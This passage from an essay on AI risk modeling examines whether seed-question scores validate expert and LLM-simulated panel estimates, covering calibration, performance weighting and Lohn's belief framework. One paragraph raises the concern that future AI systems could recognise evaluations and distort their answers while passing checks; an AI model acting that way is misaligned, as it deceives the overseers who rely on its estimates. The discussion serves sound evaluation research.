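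These correlations compare forecasters' short-run accuracy with their risk estimates, because nobody knows the true risk. If the typical estimate was much too low and skill carried over, the more accurate forecasters should have given higher estimates, and they did not. But if errors were spread evenly around the truth, the accurate forecasters would have been closer to the middle, and a correlation would miss that. The results therefore suggest that giving accurate forecasters more weight would have changed the typical estimate little, much as in the study of biological risk, but they do not prove that short-run skill is useless for long-run questions.

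### Does forecasting skill carry across subjects?

Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, analyzed two seasons of a geopolitical forecasting tournament and found that intelligence, measured beforehand, consistently predicted accuracy. In a talk the same year, *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021) ranked past accuracy above every other predictor. Both results support the view that forecasters' accuracy is stable across questions, though the tournament covered only geopolitics.

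*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* presents a newer, one-hour test that explains 75 percent of the variance in people's accuracy about a wide variety of events (a correlation of 0.87). Sensitivity to base rates (how often a kind of event usually happens) and skill at Bayesian reasoning predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence. The test's forecasting questions closely resemble seed questions. Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues explain in *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency* that people state five quantiles for a future quantity, while a classical-model expert usually states three.

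This seems to clash with the 1988 experiment in which answers to general-knowledge questions did not predict experts' performance in their own field. Both findings could be right, because specialist panelists may be much more alike in general skill than the people who took the test. If the standard deviation of panelists' test scores were a third as large, and the relationship otherwise stayed the same, the test would explain 25 percent of the variance in their accuracy instead of 75. Differences in what they know about ransomware or virology would then matter more.

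An hour of testing still adds little time to a two-day elicitation, and a general test has the advantage that nobody at an AI company knows the answers. A newsletter commentary also titled *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* notes that the test is better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best. It is therefore more useful for deciding whose estimates need a second look than for choosing one expert to receive most of the weight.

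### Simulated experts that passed the check and still disagreed

Language models can answer far more seed questions than people can, so researchers can use them to study what happens after a panel passes a seed test. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) built panels of five simulated experts with different backgrounds and used them to estimate inputs for risk models. They argue that any estimator of unobservable quantities must first do well on similar quantities with known answers. They call failure on this test "disqualifying" but accept that passing does not prove the estimator is accurate on the unobservable quantities.

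To check the panels, Lorenz and Fritz hid one result at a time from three cybersecurity benchmarks. They gave the panel the remaining results with descriptions of the AI agents, and asked for the missing success rate. Estimates from panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. Their average errors were 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12.3 to 20.0 for guessing the average of the other agents. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22, so the estimates had evidently relied on information the models already had about the systems.

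The ranges were much worse than the central estimates, containing the true value in only 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as calibrated intervals. If an analyst treated them as 90 percent ranges, the best figure would match Expert A, who missed two answers in ten, and the worst would match Expert B, who missed six. A panel whose central estimates correlate very well with the true values can therefore still get a very poor calibration score.

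Lorenz and Fritz next had the panels repeat SaferAI's ransomware study. The panels' medians for most of the probabilities were close to those of the human experts, but their medians for two counts were far from the experts'. The table shows the medians for the most capable hypothetical AI system.

| Node | Value without AI | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 10 | 27 | 175 | 30 |
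| Attempts per group | 200 | 310 | 900 | 400 |

Multiplying the two counts gives about 8,400 attempts for GPT-5.1 and 157,500 for Claude Opus 4.1. If everything else in the model stayed the same, the expected damage would differ by the same factor, about 19. The two panels had passed the benchmark check almost equally well, so a modeler had no reason to believe one over the other based on their scores. Both named the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but disagreed about how far those limits were from being reached.

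The benchmark check covered what AI systems can do, but the counts depend on how criminals would respond. Seeds about criminals, such as the number of ransomware groups a tracking firm will list next quarter, might have shown a difference between the panels. The check suited capability nodes, but applying its result to the rest of the model would have been a mistake.

Another gap came from the question's wording. The question was meant to cover only victims who pay, and the briefing sheet gave an average ransom of $550,000 for them and a payment rate of 30 percent. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. One Claude panelist read the question correctly and answered $575,000, but cut the estimate to $275,000 after seeing the panel's average. Once Lorenz and Fritz made the condition explicit, every panelist started within 6 percent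 of $550,000. An expert with a perfect seed score can misread a node in the same way, and only the written reasons or a trial run would reveal the mistake.

### What the 2026 workshop said about missing ground truth

Human panels, too, must estimate things they cannot check. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts in fields including AI safety, cybersecurity and risk modeling. Modelers can check flood predictions against flood records, but the catastrophes in AI risk models have not happened, records of near misses are poor, and waiting for the outcomes would defeat the purpose of the models. The participants did not agree on what standard of validation should be enough.

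Jackson and colleagues did identify some partial checks. One is sensitivity analysis, which shows how much each node affects the result. If large changes to a node barely move the result, an error there does little harm. Modelers can therefore reserve scarce seed questions for the nodes that matter more, but the analysis cannot show that any estimate is right. Like SaferAI's researchers, Jackson and colleagues also propose checking a model's estimates against uplift trials. They warn that as attackers' unrecorded use of AI grows, these trials may become the only way to measure what AI adds.

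The participants did not settle whether superforecasters can judge how much an AI system helps with one step of a cyberattack, and they were divided about simulated experts. Jackson and colleagues see a risk of circularity in using language models to estimate the dangers of language models, especially if future systems can tell when they are being evaluated. Seed questions would be a weak defense against this because a system that recognized a test could answer them well and distort its answers to the target questions, as could a human expert with a stake in the result.

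How much validation a node needs also depends on what the model is for. If a modeler is comparing two defenses that each lower an attack's probability of success, a sixfold error in the number of ransomware groups doesn't change their ranking, because it multiplies the damage equally under both. If a regulator wants to know whether expected damage exceeds $1 billion, the same error could reverse the answer. Jackson and colleagues think rough estimates may be enough for choosing between mitigations, while setting thresholds may require conservative assumptions and upper bounds.

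### A reason for caution, or false authority?

A bad seed score can be more informative than a good one about how well a specialist will estimate a node. Suppose that 40 of 100 specialists would estimate a certain node well. Of those 40, 90 percent pass the seed test, and so do half of the other 60. The 66 who pass include 36 good estimators, or 55 percent, a modest improvement on the 40 percent in the full group. The 34 who fail include 4 good estimators, or 12 percent. These numbers are invented, but the pattern will appear whenever good estimators rarely fail and poor ones often pass.

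This pattern is plausible. Someone whose ranges are much too narrow for quantities with plenty of data is unlikely to become more careful when the data run out. But an expert can score well on patching rates without knowing how a terrorist group would use an AI system that does not exist yet. The seeds must still be somewhat relevant to the node, because if good and poor estimators of the node pass the seeds equally often, a bad score is uninformative too. A bad score could also be unfair if a single unexpected event pushed several seed answers in the same direction.

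The case against using seed scores on distant nodes is that readers will misinterpret them. A calibration score of 0.83 describes answers about software patches or laboratory courses, but a regulator who sees it beside a combined distribution will naturally assume that someone has tested the estimate of catastrophe. Performance weighting makes this worse by narrowing the ranges. The narrower ranges came with some loss of calibration on held-out seeds, and nobody can measure the size of that loss on a node that can't be checked.

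The two arguments are compatible if the analyst uses the scores differently for different nodes. Performance weights seem defensible for capability results, trial effects and the totals in incident reports. For attackers' choices and unseen catastrophes, equal weights are the more honest choice. The analyst should then add a second result that excludes anyone who did extremely badly on the seeds. Its cut-off should be low, perhaps 0.001, because the usual 0.05 would have removed all but four of the World Health Organization's 72 experts. The analyst should also note beside each such node that the seeds did not test it.

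### Lohn's alternative to a single probability

Asking for a single probability may be part of the problem for the most distant nodes. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability mixes up randomness with ignorance. He imagines a six-sided die with three sides seen, one with a star and two blank. One side is known to have a star, so the "Belief" in a star is 1/6. Four sides could have stars, counting the three unseen ones, so the "Plausibility" of a star is 4/6. A person asked for a probability might reasonably say 1/3, which doesn't show how much of the die is unknown.

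Lohn would have experts divide their judgment into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. The implied probability is the first part divided by the sum of the first two. A policymaker would want to know whether an expert who says 25 percent means (0.25, 0.75, 0), a confident judgment that catastrophe is unlikely, or (0.001, 0.003, 0.996), an admission that she hardly knows anything.

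Turning a stated probability into three parts requires an assumption, however, and that assumption can affect the result more than the expert's answer does. Lohn gives the example of two independent experts who are 15 and 20 percent confident of catastrophe. If the analyst treats the rest of each judgment as ignorance, their combined Belief is 32 percent. If the analyst treats it as certainty that no catastrophe will occur, the combined Belief is 3 or 4 percent, depending on the rule for handling conflict between the experts. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange and varied results, and says his main aim is better communication rather than accuracy.

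Lohn's approach also gives up the classical model's main benefit, which is testing experts' judgments against observations, because hardly any observation could show that an expert's stated ignorance was wrong. Lohn thinks probability often works for cyber intrusions, which are common enough to produce statistics. This suggests that experts can give quantiles for nodes whose answers will become known, and the analyst can score them. For catastrophes that have never happened, the analyst can add Lohn's two questions about how strong the evidence is for and against. The analyst should not use seed scores to measure an expert's reliability in Lohn's formulas, because a calibration score of 0.83 is a p-value and does not mean that the expert is right 83 percent of the time.

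### A test that could start now

Whether seed performance predicts accuracy can be tested for every kind of node except the most distant. An analyst could recruit machine learning and cyber specialists and give each 15 seed questions in their own field that resolve within six months. In the same sessions, the specialists would give ranges for 24 target nodes that resolve between six months and two years later: eight capability results, eight trial effects and eight incident rates. At 20 questions a day, the 39 questions would take about two days.

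The targets must not depend on conditions that take longer to settle than the targets themselves. For example, some of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 cybercrime forecasts assume slow AI progress through 2030 and others assume rapid progress, so nobody can be sure which to score until then. An unconditional range for the FBI's 2027 cybercrime total would avoid the problem.

After the seeds resolve and before any target does, the analyst would publish the weights and both the performance-weighted and equal-weighted answers to every target. The analyst would publish the rules for choosing the cut-off and canceling questions from the start, and would also publish forecasts from the two simple rules that individuals failed to beat in the tournament. Two years later, anyone could check which set of 90 percent ranges contained the truth more often, how wide the ranges were, and which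 medians came closer to it.

Comparing the two combined answers on one panel would provide only one trial of the weighting scheme. Testing whether panelists with better seed scores were also more accurate on each kind of target would reveal more, but it needs a fairly large group. About 29 panelists would give an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant result if the correlation were 0.5, but the correlation of 0.24 in the earlier example would require about 134. The Forecasting Research Institute already surveys AI experts every month, so adding seeds and tail quantiles to its panel might be easier than recruiting a new one.

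A new round every six months would reduce the chance that one jump in AI progress decides the whole comparison. The most useful result would be how the correlation between seed scores and accuracy varies across kinds of node. If seed scores predicted capability results but not incident rates, modelers would have good reason not to use performance weights for incident rates, let alone for attackers' choices. If the correlation held for all three kinds of node, extending the weights to others, such as attackers' choices, would still be a guess, but a better one than it is today.
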